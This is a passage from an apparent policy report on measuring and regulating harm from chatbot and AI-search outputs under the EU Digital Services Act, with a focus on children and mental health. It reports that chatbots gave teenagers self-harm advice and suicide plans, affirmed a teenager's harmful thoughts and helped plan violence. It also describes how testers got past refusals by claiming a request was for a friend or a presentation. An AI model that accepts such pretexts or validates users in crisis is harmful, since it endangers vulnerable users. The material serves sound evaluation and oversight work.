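The British chatbot gap has a different cause. Encouraging self-harm was on the list from the start, but Parliament's definition of the services left out one-to-one chatbots. The DSA has a similar weakness, since its broad categories do not protect someone who uses a chatbot that has not been designated. Australia's rules cover that chatbot, but their list is fairly narrow. A legislature could combine Australia's coverage of services with the DSA's attention to design and effects, though small providers would then have to do the open-ended analysis that the EU now requires only of the largest.

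## Measuring harm from generated outputs

Whether a law lists harms or describes them broadly, a provider has to estimate how often each harm happens and how badly it affects people. For generated outputs, this involves four quantities. The test failure rate is the share of prepared prompts that lead the model to give a harmful answer. Prevalence is the share of all answers given to users that contain the harm. Exposure is how many people receive those answers, how often, and who they are. Effect is the change in people's beliefs, behaviour or health compared with what would have happened without the answers.

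The table follows one harm through all four. A chatbot used by about 159 million people, who each receive ten answers a month, sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. All the results are invented.

| Quantity | What it measures | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Test failure rate | Share of test prompts about doses that draw a dangerous answer | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Prevalence | Share of all real answers that recommend a dangerous dose | 5 in a million, or about 8,000 a month |
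| Exposure | People who receive such an answer | 6,000 a month, 500 of them several times |
| Effect | People who take too much because of the chatbot | 40 a month |

### Why one quantity cannot replace another

The test failure rate in the table is 4,000 times the prevalence, because the testers ask only about doses and most users ask about something else. To estimate prevalence from the failure rate, the company must multiply it by the share of real requests that resemble the test. If one request in 4,000 concerns a dose, a 2% failure rate gives a prevalence of 5 in a million. The calculation works only if the test prompts resemble what users actually type. A tester may ask for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, while a real user mentions, halfway through a long message about toothache, that he has already taken eight tablets.

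Prevalence doesn't measure how harmful answers are distributed across users. The same 8,000 answers could reach 8,000 people once each, or 80 people a hundred times each. The European Commission's preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 on TikTok's main feed concern this kind of repetition. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports the Commission's objection that TikTok had not adequately assessed the risk of recommending one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. One video about loneliness may do no harm, so a count of harmful videos would miss the person who watches fifty in an evening. A count of harmful chatbot answers would likewise miss someone who receives fifty sympathetic replies that each make it a little easier not to call a friend.

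Exposure also varies between groups of users. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, examined 10,742 TikTok videos and classed 59% of those shown to new accounts as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*). Long-time users may see much less of this material or much more, because their feeds follow their past viewing.

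Exposure is a poor guide to effect. Some of the 6,000 people in the table are pharmacists testing the chatbot, some notice the mistake, and some would have found the same wrong dose on a web forum. Only the 40 who took too much because of the chatbot count towards the effect. A slight political slant may reach every user and still change very few votes.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a company sends its chatbot 3,000 test prompts and receives no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 harmless answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this approximation, 3 divided by the number of trials, the rule of three. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but the test cannot support a stronger claim.

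On a large service, a 0.1% rate of harmful answers can still mean a large number of them. ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million monthly EU users before its designation. If each of them received ten answers a month, which is an invented figure, the total would be about 1.6 billion answers, and a 0.1% rate would mean about 1.6 million harmful answers a month. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a later average of 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to September 2026, which would raise the number of harmful answers to about 1.9 million a month.

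These are upper limits, and the true number could be far smaller, even zero. But the company would need about 4.8 million test prompts without a failure to lower the limit for 159.1 million users to 1,000 harmful answers a month.

Even the 0.1% limit applies to real use only if the prompts are a random sample of real requests. Testers usually pick difficult prompts, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower, but it may be higher if the developer trained the model on prompts much like those in the test. Testing is better suited to finding faults than to ruling them out. If one prompt reliably produces instructions for a bomb, the company has a fault to fix, whatever the prevalence of harmful outputs.

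### Why generated outputs are hard to sample

Researchers outside a platform can collect its public posts and assess them. Digital Watch's *TikTok disinformation study raises concerns over AI content and EU regulation* describes how Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, did this in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback found misleading elements in about one in four TikTok posts, a higher share than on Facebook, YouTube or X. The study covered topics such as health, politics and climate, so the result may not hold for topics such as cooking, but another team could repeat the study to check the result.

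Nobody outside the company can do the same with chatbot conversations, which are private. Grok's public replies on X were an exception, so campaigners could sample its images. Users post screenshots of strange or alarming chatbot answers but rarely of dull ones, so a collection of screenshots is weak evidence of how common such answers are.

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time because the model chooses its words partly by chance. If a prompt draws a harmful answer once in 50 attempts, a tester who tries it once will miss the fault 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester must repeat the prompt about 150 times. With a fixed number of answers to test, more repetition means fewer prompts. A test of 3,000 answers could cover only 20 prompts at 150 attempts each, and even thorough results for those 20 would be a poor guide to how the chatbot answers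 everything else people ask.

Long conversations also make harm harder to measure. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and the chances are independent, then about 9.5% of conversations with 100 replies will contain at least one harmful reply. A company could therefore correctly report the same fault as "one answer in a thousand" or "almost one long conversation in ten". In practice, the replies are probably not independent, because each one depends on what came before. A chatbot that would reject a delusion in its first reply may go along with it after the user has insisted for eighty messages that it is true, and tests that use a single prompt would not detect this.

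Personal settings also affect a chatbot's outputs. Chatbots can draw on earlier conversations, follow standing instructions and apply different rules to users who appear to be under 18. A researcher with a new account sees what a new user would see, much as in Kapwing's study of TikTok. Researchers can invent users and build up a history for each, but they have to guess which histories are common.

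Results also differ by language. The EU has 24 official languages, so a test of 3,000 prompts divided equally among them has 125 in each. If none of the answers is harmful, the upper limit on the rate for any one language is still about 2.4%, which is too high to be informative about a rare harm. An average can also hide a high rate in a language with few users. Suppose 0.5% of answers in Maltese are harmful, compared with 0.01% in the other languages, and one answer in a thousand is in Maltese. The overall rate is then about 0.0105%, barely above 0.01%, although Maltese speakers face fifty times the risk.

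Finally, companies keep changing the product. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes searches about the German government that AlgorithmWatch made in September 2025. Google had said its AI summaries, AI Overviews, would not appear for political topics, but AlgorithmWatch easily obtained some, including several that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor after he had left office. When it tried again some weeks later, political summaries had become less common. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google had changed the system in response to a complaint or for some other reason. Its Swiss sister organisation, AlgorithmWatch CH, has since studied AI summaries in Switzerland, where it found almost no systematic data on how they behave.

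A company needs very large samples to tell whether a new model produces a rare harm more often than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled from 0.01% to 0.02% of answers, it must judge roughly 235,000 answers from each model. Few outside researchers could afford to judge that many, and the company might replace the model before they finished.

### Finding rare harm among real answers

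A provider can avoid the problem of unrealistic prompts by examining real answers. There are too many for people to read, so the provider would normally use a classifier, a program that sorts answers into harmful and harmless. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it does not flag.

Suppose that 0.01% of answers are harmful and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. These figures are invented, but a classifier this accurate would be impressive. A million answers include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless answers, or about 1,000, so only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged answers are harmful. A company that reported the flag rate as the prevalence of harmful answers would overstate that prevalence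 about elevenfold.

If the company knows how accurate the classifier is, it can correct for the errors:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms from the flag rate, and dividing by the denominator corrects for harmful answers the classifier misses. In this example, the flag rate is 0.00109, so the true prevalence is 0.00009 / 0.899, or about 0.01%.

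When the harm is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly distort the corrected estimate. If the company believes the specificity is 99.91% when it is really 99.9%, the formula gives 0.021%, roughly double the true figure. The same error of 0.01 percentage points in the other direction gives an estimate slightly below zero, which is impossible. To know the specificity to within 0.01 points, the company would need to run the classifier on about 380,000 answers that people had already judged harmless. Classifier errors distort the estimate much less when the harm is common, as with the sexualised images in CCDH's sample from Grok.

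It takes less work to have people read the flagged answers. Reviewers could read all 1,090, find the 90 harmful ones and divide by the sensitivity of 0.9 to reach 100. This estimate doesn't depend on the specificity, but the company still has to know how many harmful answers the classifier missed. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged answers and find nothing wrong, the rate of harmful answers among the unflagged could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. That would be about 3,000 missed answers in the million, although in this example there are only ten. Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as harmful, and they often won't agree about something like emotional manipulation.

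A prevalence figure in a risk assessment, such as "0.02% of conversations", could be double the true rate or a small fraction of it. A regulator should therefore ask what the classifier's error rates are and how the company measured them.

### Counts without a known total

Companies often publish how much content they have found, which is much easier to count than how much exists. TikTok, for example, labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir report that about 70% of the labels were automatic, which means roughly 53 million were automatic and 23 million were not.

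The count of labelled videos would equal the number of AI-generated videos on TikTok only if every AI-generated video was labelled and no other video was. If TikTok labelled half of them, there were about 150 million, and if it labelled a tenth, there were more than 750 million. Calculating the share of uploads that were AI-generated would also require the total number of videos uploaded in the year.

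An increase in labels is just as ambiguous, because people may be making more AI videos or the platform may be finding more of them. In September 2025, TikTok (2025) reported that creators had labelled more than 8.7 million AI videos, a rise of 36%, and that automatic labels had grown by 81% to about 5.5 million. Over the same period, it had extended its use of Content Credentials, information attached to a file that records how it was made, and added a visible watermark to AI videos made with its own camera. TikTok said these steps had helped make labelling more consistent.

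TikTok could use data it already has to estimate how many AI-generated videos have no label. It could run its automatic detector on the videos that creators labelled themselves. If the detector recognised half of them, a reasonable first guess would be that it also misses half of the AI-generated videos that creators did not label, so 53 million automatic labels would imply another 53 million videos without any label. The true number would probably be higher, because someone who wants to pass off a fake as real may remove the information that the detector relies on. A more reliable method would be to draw a random sample of several thousand videos from all uploads and have specialists identify the AI-generated ones. If TikTok drew the sample in proportion to views, the result would describe what people see instead of what they upload.

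Removal rates have a similar weakness. TikTok says that in the second half of 2025 it "proactively" removed more than 98% of videos that broke its integrity and authenticity rules, before anyone reported them. But it can only count violations that somebody found. If 10,000 videos broke the rules and TikTok found 98 of them itself and two more through reports, it could still give a figure of 98%.

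### Measuring effects

To measure the effect of a generated output, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They cannot observe the same person both with and without the output, so they have to find a comparison group of similar people who did not see it.

A randomised trial creates a comparison group by chance. A company might, for example, recruit 2,000 volunteers, switch on the chatbot's memory for a random half and compare how lonely each group feels after eight weeks. The two groups should be alike on average in everything except the memory, so a difference too large to be luck is good evidence that the memory caused it. Researchers cannot ethically give people dangerous answers, but a company can introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its users first and see whether they fare better than the rest.

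Such trials work poorly for rare outcomes. If a severe harm affects one person in 10,000 over a year, a trial needs roughly 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the chatbot doubles the risk. Large companies have enough users for this and already run randomised experiments (A/B tests) to decide which features to keep. Outside researchers have asked for data from these tests. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) mentions the request in notes from a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

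The main limit of a trial is that both groups live in the same society. Suppose AI summaries take so many readers from a local newspaper that it closes. People in the trial who never saw a summary lose the newspaper too, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the harm. An eight-week trial would also end long before the newspaper closed.

Companies often release a feature in some countries before others, and researchers can use this staggered rollout to study larger groups. Suppose visits to news sites fall by 12% in a country that receives AI summaries in March, and by 4% over the same months in a country that doesn't receive them until September. The 4% fall reflects other causes, such as a quiet season for news, and the remaining eight percentage points are the estimated effect of the summaries.

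The estimate depends on the assumption that visits in the two countries would otherwise have changed alike. An election or a new paywall in one of them could spoil the comparison. Researchers can check whether visits moved together in the months before the launch. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven. The comparison also ends in September, when the second country receives the summaries. Harm that builds over years, such as declining trust in the press, will hardly have begun by then. False claims that spread from one country to the other would also make the effect look smaller than it is.

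Researchers can compare a chatbot with ordinary search, which many people would use instead. They could give participants a set of health questions, randomly assign each person to one of the two tools, and then check what the participants believe. If 8% of the chatbot group and 6% of the search group end up with a dangerous misunderstanding (hypothetical figures), the chatbot's effect relative to search is two percentage points. Auditors who tested only the chatbot would attribute all eight points to it.

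Comparing searches with and without Google's AI Overviews is less reliable when the summaries are not randomly assigned. The search analytics company SISTRIX examined more than 100 million search terms in Germany. *AI Overviews in Germany* reports that the share of searches leading to a click on the top result falls from 27% to 11% where an AI Overview appears, and estimates the total loss at 265 million clicks a month. But Google decides which searches receive a summary. If it favours simple factual questions, people might have clicked less on those results anyway, and the summaries would explain only part of the gap. The size of the loss also depends on which searches are averaged. AI Overviews appear for about a fifth of the search terms, and the average loss across all terms is 6.6%, ranging from about 1% in some industries to more than 24% in others.

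Ordinary search is becoming less useful as a baseline because its results now include generated answers. Comparing individuals also fails to measure the danger of a monoculture, in which millions of people receive the same mistaken answer.

None of these designs compares the European Union with an equivalent society without chatbots. An assessment of harm to society therefore has to combine measured effects on individuals, data on exposure, and assumptions about how people and institutions influence one another. It is reasonable to expect providers to state those assumptions and say how much the result would change if they were wrong.

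### Who holds the data

The provider holds nearly all the data these methods need, including the conversations, the results of its own experiments and the dates on which it changed the model. Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers two ways to obtain some of it.

Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to a company for data that is already publicly accessible on its designated service. For a social network, this can include posts, view counts and comments. AlgorithmWatch says that in October 2025 it, the Mozilla Foundation and a group that tracks data requests asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in EU countries. Such lists would be good evidence of exposure, but a chatbot has no most-viewed answers to list. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that Article 40(12) will give researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface,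 but that leaves out almost everything people discuss with it.

X rejects about three quarters of these requests, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to conference notes by Bruns. The European Commission can enforce the duty, and its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) mentions several proceedings over public data, as well as commitments from AliExpress and a fine for X.

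Under Article 40(4), only vetted researchers can obtain internal data. Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the company's home country decides. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants should first consider whether public data would be enough, and must show that the data and period they request are necessary and proportionate. Because so many large companies have their EU base in Ireland, the Irish regulator handles most applications.

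AlgorithmWatch was among the first to apply for access, in the week the rules took effect in late October 2025. It had also tried on 17 February 2024, when access was originally supposed to begin, with a request about chatbots and the European Parliament elections, but delays in implementing the rules held up access for 20 months. AlgorithmWatch sent its new request to the German coordinator. To find out how much traffic news publishers are losing, it asked Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the AI Overview and stay on Google.

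Google already has some of this analysis. It submitted an ad hoc risk assessment for AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. AlgorithmWatch complains that outsiders have to rely on Google's account of what the assessment contains. Oliver Marsh, the group's head of tech research, said companies had "continually asked us to trust" that they had good data on risks.

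The data AlgorithmWatch requested would improve on outside estimates such as SISTRIX's, because Google can see what each user does after a search. But it would not be enough to establish that the summaries caused people to click less, since searches with summaries may differ in other ways from those without. If Google ever withheld the summaries from a random group of users, the results of that experiment would be more valuable than a much larger set of ordinary search records.

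Progress on vetted access has been slow. The Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most concerning social media and some concerning AI features. Coordinators were still assessing the applications at that point. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access, but the group's announcements describe only a request. According to Bruns, Weller said in her lecture on 16 September that no application had been approved yet.

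In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an unsuccessful request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and were rejected on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven criteria. The researchers work full-time at Dutch universities, but they had not proved their status because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had also not said enough about data security or about how they would publish results while protecting personal data.

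Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for their unsuccessful application. They advise other researchers to treat the application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Strict checks are reasonable for such sensitive data, but if researchers at two universities could not prepare a successful application, a small charity that wants to study companion chatbots has little chance.

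Applicants also have to guess what data the company holds. The DSA requires providers to publish data catalogues, but Weller called these underdeveloped and superficial. The law also doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to limit the term to predefined, anonymous, aggregated figures. For chatbots, that reading would exclude much of the data that matters, since a table of monthly totals cannot show how a conversation went wrong over several weeks.

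### Studying chats while keeping them private

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and crimes, often in more detail than they would post online. Removing names gives limited protection, because a description of someone's job, town and divorce may be enough to identify them. Conversations also contain information about other people, who have not agreed to its use.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect and keep no more personal data than they need. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, regards this as compatible with the DSA. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) says that minimising data can help to reduce systemic risks, and that a provider that identifies such risks will probably have to carry out a separate data protection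 assessment. In practice, minimising data can still conflict with measuring risk. A company that deletes conversations after a month protects its users from leaks, but it can no longer find out whether six months of conversations made some of them more isolated.

Several methods reduce the conflict, but each has a drawback. For example, a company can run a classifier internally and release only totals. Outsiders then learn nothing about any one user, but they also can't see the classifier's errors, which may outnumber the actual cases when a harm is rare.

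Another method uses a language model to summarise each conversation without names or other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and researchers see only groups that contain more than a minimum number of users. This can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, which a classifier built for a known harm would miss. But the minimum hides small groups, and severe harms are often rare. With a minimum of 1,000 users, a dangerous pattern that affects 200 people will not appear. The language model may also leave out the detail that made a conversation harmful.

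Researchers can also ask people to donate their conversations. Weller recommends combining data obtained under the DSA with donations and material that researchers collect themselves. Donors give consent and can explain what happened after a conversation, which company logs don't record. But donors are volunteers, and people who are ashamed of a conversation are unlikely to share it.

A fourth possibility is secure access, in which researchers work with the conversations on a protected computer and staff check that only statistics leave it. This allows the closest study of how harm develops, but the findings are hard to verify. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that peer reviewers could not see the data, and suggest that research this sensitive may need new forms of review and publication.

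An auditor could check part of a company's measurements without reading anyone's messages. The auditor could write several thousand artificial conversations, some of them harmful, mix them into the real ones without telling the team that runs the classifier, and count how many of the harmful ones the classifier flags. This would give an independent estimate of sensitivity for the kinds of harm in the artificial conversations. To estimate specificity, the auditor would still need a very large number of real, harmless conversations, which donors could provide.

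## Harm to children and to mental well-being

Many children use chatbots for company as well as for homework. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) cites a poll in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, a category that included general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A third of the regular teenage users had turned to one for social interaction or relationships. Some of these children are lonely or ill, and a provider has to consider how its chatbot affects them. The possible harms are too varied for one measurement to cover.

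### Four kinds of harm

Sexual images of children are illegal regardless of their effect on the viewer, so a provider can assess this harm by counting outputs, as researchers did with Grok's images on X, without measuring anyone's beliefs or behaviour. Sexual role-play in text is harder to count. *Character Flaws*, by the network analysis company Graphika, reports more than 10,000 chatbots that were labelled as sexualised minors or took part in role-play featuring them. That figure counts available chatbots, not conversations, so a few of them could account for most of the use, or hardly anyone might use them.

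Dangerous advice, such as how to hide an eating disorder, usually appears in a single reply. Reviewers can compare that reply with medical guidance, so test prompts detect such advice fairly well, though they cannot show how many children act on it.

Emotional dependence can develop even when each reply is acceptable on its own, so the provider has to monitor users over time. OpenAI looks for signs of "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships".

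Whether a reply reinforces delusions or suicidal thoughts depends on the user's state of mind. "You're right not to trust them" is ordinary sympathy for a girl whose friends have lied to her, but dangerous for a boy who believes his family is poisoning him. A classifier that evaluates one reply at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT guided him towards his death. According to PolitiFact, court records show that the chatbot affirmed many of his thoughts. PolitiFact also quotes an earlier report in which OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with the AI, "reducing their need for human interaction". Having published that warning, OpenAI can hardly argue that dependence was unforeseeable.

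### The legal basis

Points (b) and (d) of Article 34(1) both cover these harms. The rights of the child in point (b) include information, privacy and free expression as well as safety, so a provider that banned everyone under 18 would have to consider what those children would lose. Point (d) protects mental well-being at any age, including that of adults with psychosis. Recital 81 mentions interfaces that exploit children's inexperience or may cause addictive behaviour. In its preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay, the European Commission (2026) took the view that design can be enough for a breach, even without harmful content.

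Article 28 separately requires providers of online platforms that minors can use to protect these users' privacy, safety and security to a high standard, by means that are appropriate and proportionate. This duty has no threshold of 45 million users and exempts only micro and small enterprises, unless the Commission has designated their platform. A medium-sized companion app on which users publish characters for others could therefore fall under Article 28 even though its provider does not have to carry out a risk assessment under Article 34.

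Article 28, the DSA's main article on protecting minors, applies only to platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI must still assess ChatGPT's risks under Article 34. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of platform and search engine, which would give OpenAI duties under both articles. If they are wrong, the protection of children who use ChatGPT depends on how well OpenAI carries out its general duties.

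### What the guidelines on minors say about chatbots

In July 2025 the Commission published guidance on Article 28. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) deal with AI chatbots mainly as features that a company adds to a platform. They recommend that:

- the provider assess the risks to minors before making a chatbot available to them;
- the chatbot stay off until the user chooses it, and be easy to turn off again;
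- the platform not display it prominently, suggest it as a contact or list it among a child's friends;
- a warning remain within reach throughout the conversation that the chatbot is not a person and can be wrong;
- the chatbot not steer children towards purchases;
- filters detect and block prompts that the provider has identified as harmful to minors.

When a minor searches for or generates potentially harmful material, the platform should immediately show a warning and a link to a national helpline. AI tools should not be a child's main way to get support from the platform.

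Platforms should also review their risks to minors every year and after any significant change. The Commission gives the integration of generative AI tools as an example, so this threshold is clearer, and probably lower, than the "critical impact" that triggers an ad hoc assessment under Article 34.

Under the guidelines' precautionary principle, a provider with reasonable indications that a feature endangers children should act until there is evidence that the feature is not harmful. This puts the burden of proof on the provider. The rule is sensible for a feature like an affectionate persona, which a provider can switch off for minors with little loss. It is a weaker argument for removing chatbots altogether, because children would lose any help they get from them.

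The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but the Commission has committed to using them as a benchmark for Article 28. They do not interpret Articles 34 and 35, and the largest services may have to do more than the guidelines recommend. Still, Scott and Jahangir found that most providers now compare their child protection with the guidelines in their reports on systemic risk.

The guidelines contain little on emotional dependence. They advise against design that encourages excessive use, but most of their examples come from social media, such as endless scrolling. A warning that the chatbot is a machine may help a child who is confused about that, but it will probably do less for a teenager who knows this and prefers the chatbot to people. The Commission has since proposed the EU Kids Act, which would go further. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that,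 according to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

### Tests by researchers posing as teenagers

For *Fake Friend*, CCDH researchers invented three 13-year-old users: one who was depressed and suicidal, one who wanted to lose weight, and one who was curious about alcohol and drugs. They registered a ChatGPT account for each, with an American location, and entered 20 prepared prompts per account in conversations of up to two hours. The chatbot gave advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote a suicide plan after 65 minutes. When it refused a request, the researchers could usually get an answer by saying it was for a friend or a presentation.

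CCDH then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers use. Its staff judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) to be harmful, and 297 of those offered a follow-up, such as a more personalised plan.

The 53% is the share of replies in CCDH's test that were harmful. CCDH wrote the prompts to reflect severe problems, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often teenagers in general receive harmful replies. CCDH sometimes describes the result as 53% of prompts, but it counted replies, and the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful reply could be much higher. The sample of 1,200 replies is also smaller than it looks, because it came from only 60 prompts, each with 20 replies. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if all the replies were independent, but about 13 points if the replies to each prompt were nearly identical.

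The API test also bypassed the children's accounts, so it could not show whether ChatGPT treated a registered 13-year-old more carefully than an adult. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, the model CCDH tested, as ChatGPT's default. The study is still good evidence of a fault in the 2025 product, because a safeguard is weak if it fails when a child mentions a school presentation.

The researchers' transcripts also contain some signs of benefit. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour before giving detailed plans, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). It also often supplied a crisis hotline. A reply can therefore both refer a child to help and endanger her, which a simple label of "harmful" or "safe" cannot record.

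CCDH and CNN later tested ten chatbots with accounts for two 13-year-old boys, one in Virginia and one in Dublin. Eight of the ten helped plan violent crimes in more than half of their responses, according to *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026). These failure rates again come from prompts chosen to be dangerous, but they make it less likely that the problem was limited to one company or model.

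### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI has access to real user conversations, which outside testers lack. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), it estimated how many users show signs of three problems. It also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem and measured the share of replies that met its own standard.

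| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Acceptable replies, previous GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

(The 0.05% of messages also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

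These small percentages represent many people because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. About 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to calculations in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

These shares describe the condition of the users, and the figure of 1.2 million is best understood as the size of a group for whom a bad answer could be very serious. The shares do not measure how common harmful answers are or what effect they have. The figure would have been the same if ChatGPT had answered every one of those people perfectly.

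The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false alarms from its detection system to miss fewer real cases, and it warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve. It does not break the figures down by age, so the number of children in the group is unknown.

To judge harm, a regulator would need to know what share of replies to distressed users are dangerous. OpenAI reports that its October update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but it does not give the rate. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many people affected. OpenAI must have estimated the rates before and after the update to calculate the reduction, so the Commission could ask for them.

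In OpenAI's October test, 9% of replies about suicide were unacceptable, but this figure does not measure how often its models fail in ordinary use, because OpenAI picked conversations in which they were likely to fail. OpenAI also reports over 95% reliability in a separate set of difficult long conversations, which is encouraging because safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on.

A more basic problem is that clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. Some agreement happens by chance, since two reviewers who each labelled a random fifth of the replies undesirable would agree on 68% of them. With this much disagreement, a claimed improvement of two or three points would mean little, though disagreement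 could hardly explain a rise from 27% to 92%.

### Whether chatbots cause the distress

Distress may lead people to use chatbots more. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 teenagers are very lonely, and 40% of the lonely ones use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10% of the others. Then 400 of the 1,300 heavy users (31%) are lonely, compared with 600 of the remaining 8,700 teenagers (7%). A survey would find loneliness more than four times as common among heavy users, although in this example the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

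A survey could find that teenagers who use chatbots heavily are lonelier because chatbots made them lonely, or because the loneliest teenagers used chatbots most, even if this slightly reduced their loneliness. Surveying the same teenagers repeatedly helps researchers check whether loneliness rose before or after heavy use began, but it cannot rule out that something else, such as a move to a new school, caused both.

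Randomised trials avoid the problem only for the factors researchers randomise. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The team randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice versions of ChatGPT, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At first the voice versions seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank with heavy use.

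The trial's most quoted finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much time to spend beyond a daily minimum, so this finding, like a survey's, cannot establish that heavier use caused these outcomes. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than going without. It provides stronger evidence about the effects of using voice rather than text, but only for adults.

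An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose that, in a trial with 10,000 people, a chatbot improves the mood of 9,990 by 0.1 points on some scale and worsens that of the other ten by 20 points. Mood improves by about 0.08 points on average, so the company could truthfully report that its product makes people happier on average, even though ten people are in serious danger. Researchers should therefore decide in advance what counts as a severe deterioration and report how many people suffer one. Even then, a trial with 1,000 people would include only one such case on average.

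In cases like Adam Raine's, conversation records can show in detail how a chatbot responded as the person got worse, which a trial's averages cannot. The records cannot show how common such cases are, or how many people similar conversations have helped. A provider needs evidence from both trials and individual cases, and a low average effect does not justify dismissing a well-documented death.

### Trials with children and uncertain ages

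Researchers running trials have to keep children away from chatbots they expect to be harmful. They also have to step in if a participant appears suicidal, which changes the outcome they are trying to measure. A trial that requires a parent's consent will tend to miss children who confide in a chatbot because they are afraid of their parents.

Companies could still run some useful trials. They could compare two safeguards that experts consider equally safe, or switch off an affectionate persona for a random half of teenage users and see whether those teenagers spend more time with friends. An independent ethics committee should approve such trials and be able to stop them early. Ordinary A/B testing doesn't have these protections by default, and a teenager in crisis has not meaningfully agreed to an experiment by accepting the terms of service.

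Providers also often do not know which users are children. When CCDH ran its test, ChatGPT users only had to state a date of birth, and nobody checked whether a parent had agreed. The European Commission does not consider self-declaration an appropriate way to establish age under Article 28. It distinguishes age verification, which relies on identity documents or other verified sources, from age estimation, which only gives an approximate age.

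Mistakes in estimating users' ages affect the data on harm to minors as well as the protection minors receive. Suppose a service has 900,000 adults and 100,000 minors, and its software recognises 90% of the minors but wrongly classifies 5% of the adults as minors. The group labelled "minors" then contains 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. If 0.6% of minors and 0.1% of adults show suicidal signs, the rate in this group is about 0.43%, so the company would understate the rate among minors by more than a quarter. The other 10,000 minors would be using the adult version, and they may well include those who tried hardest to get it.

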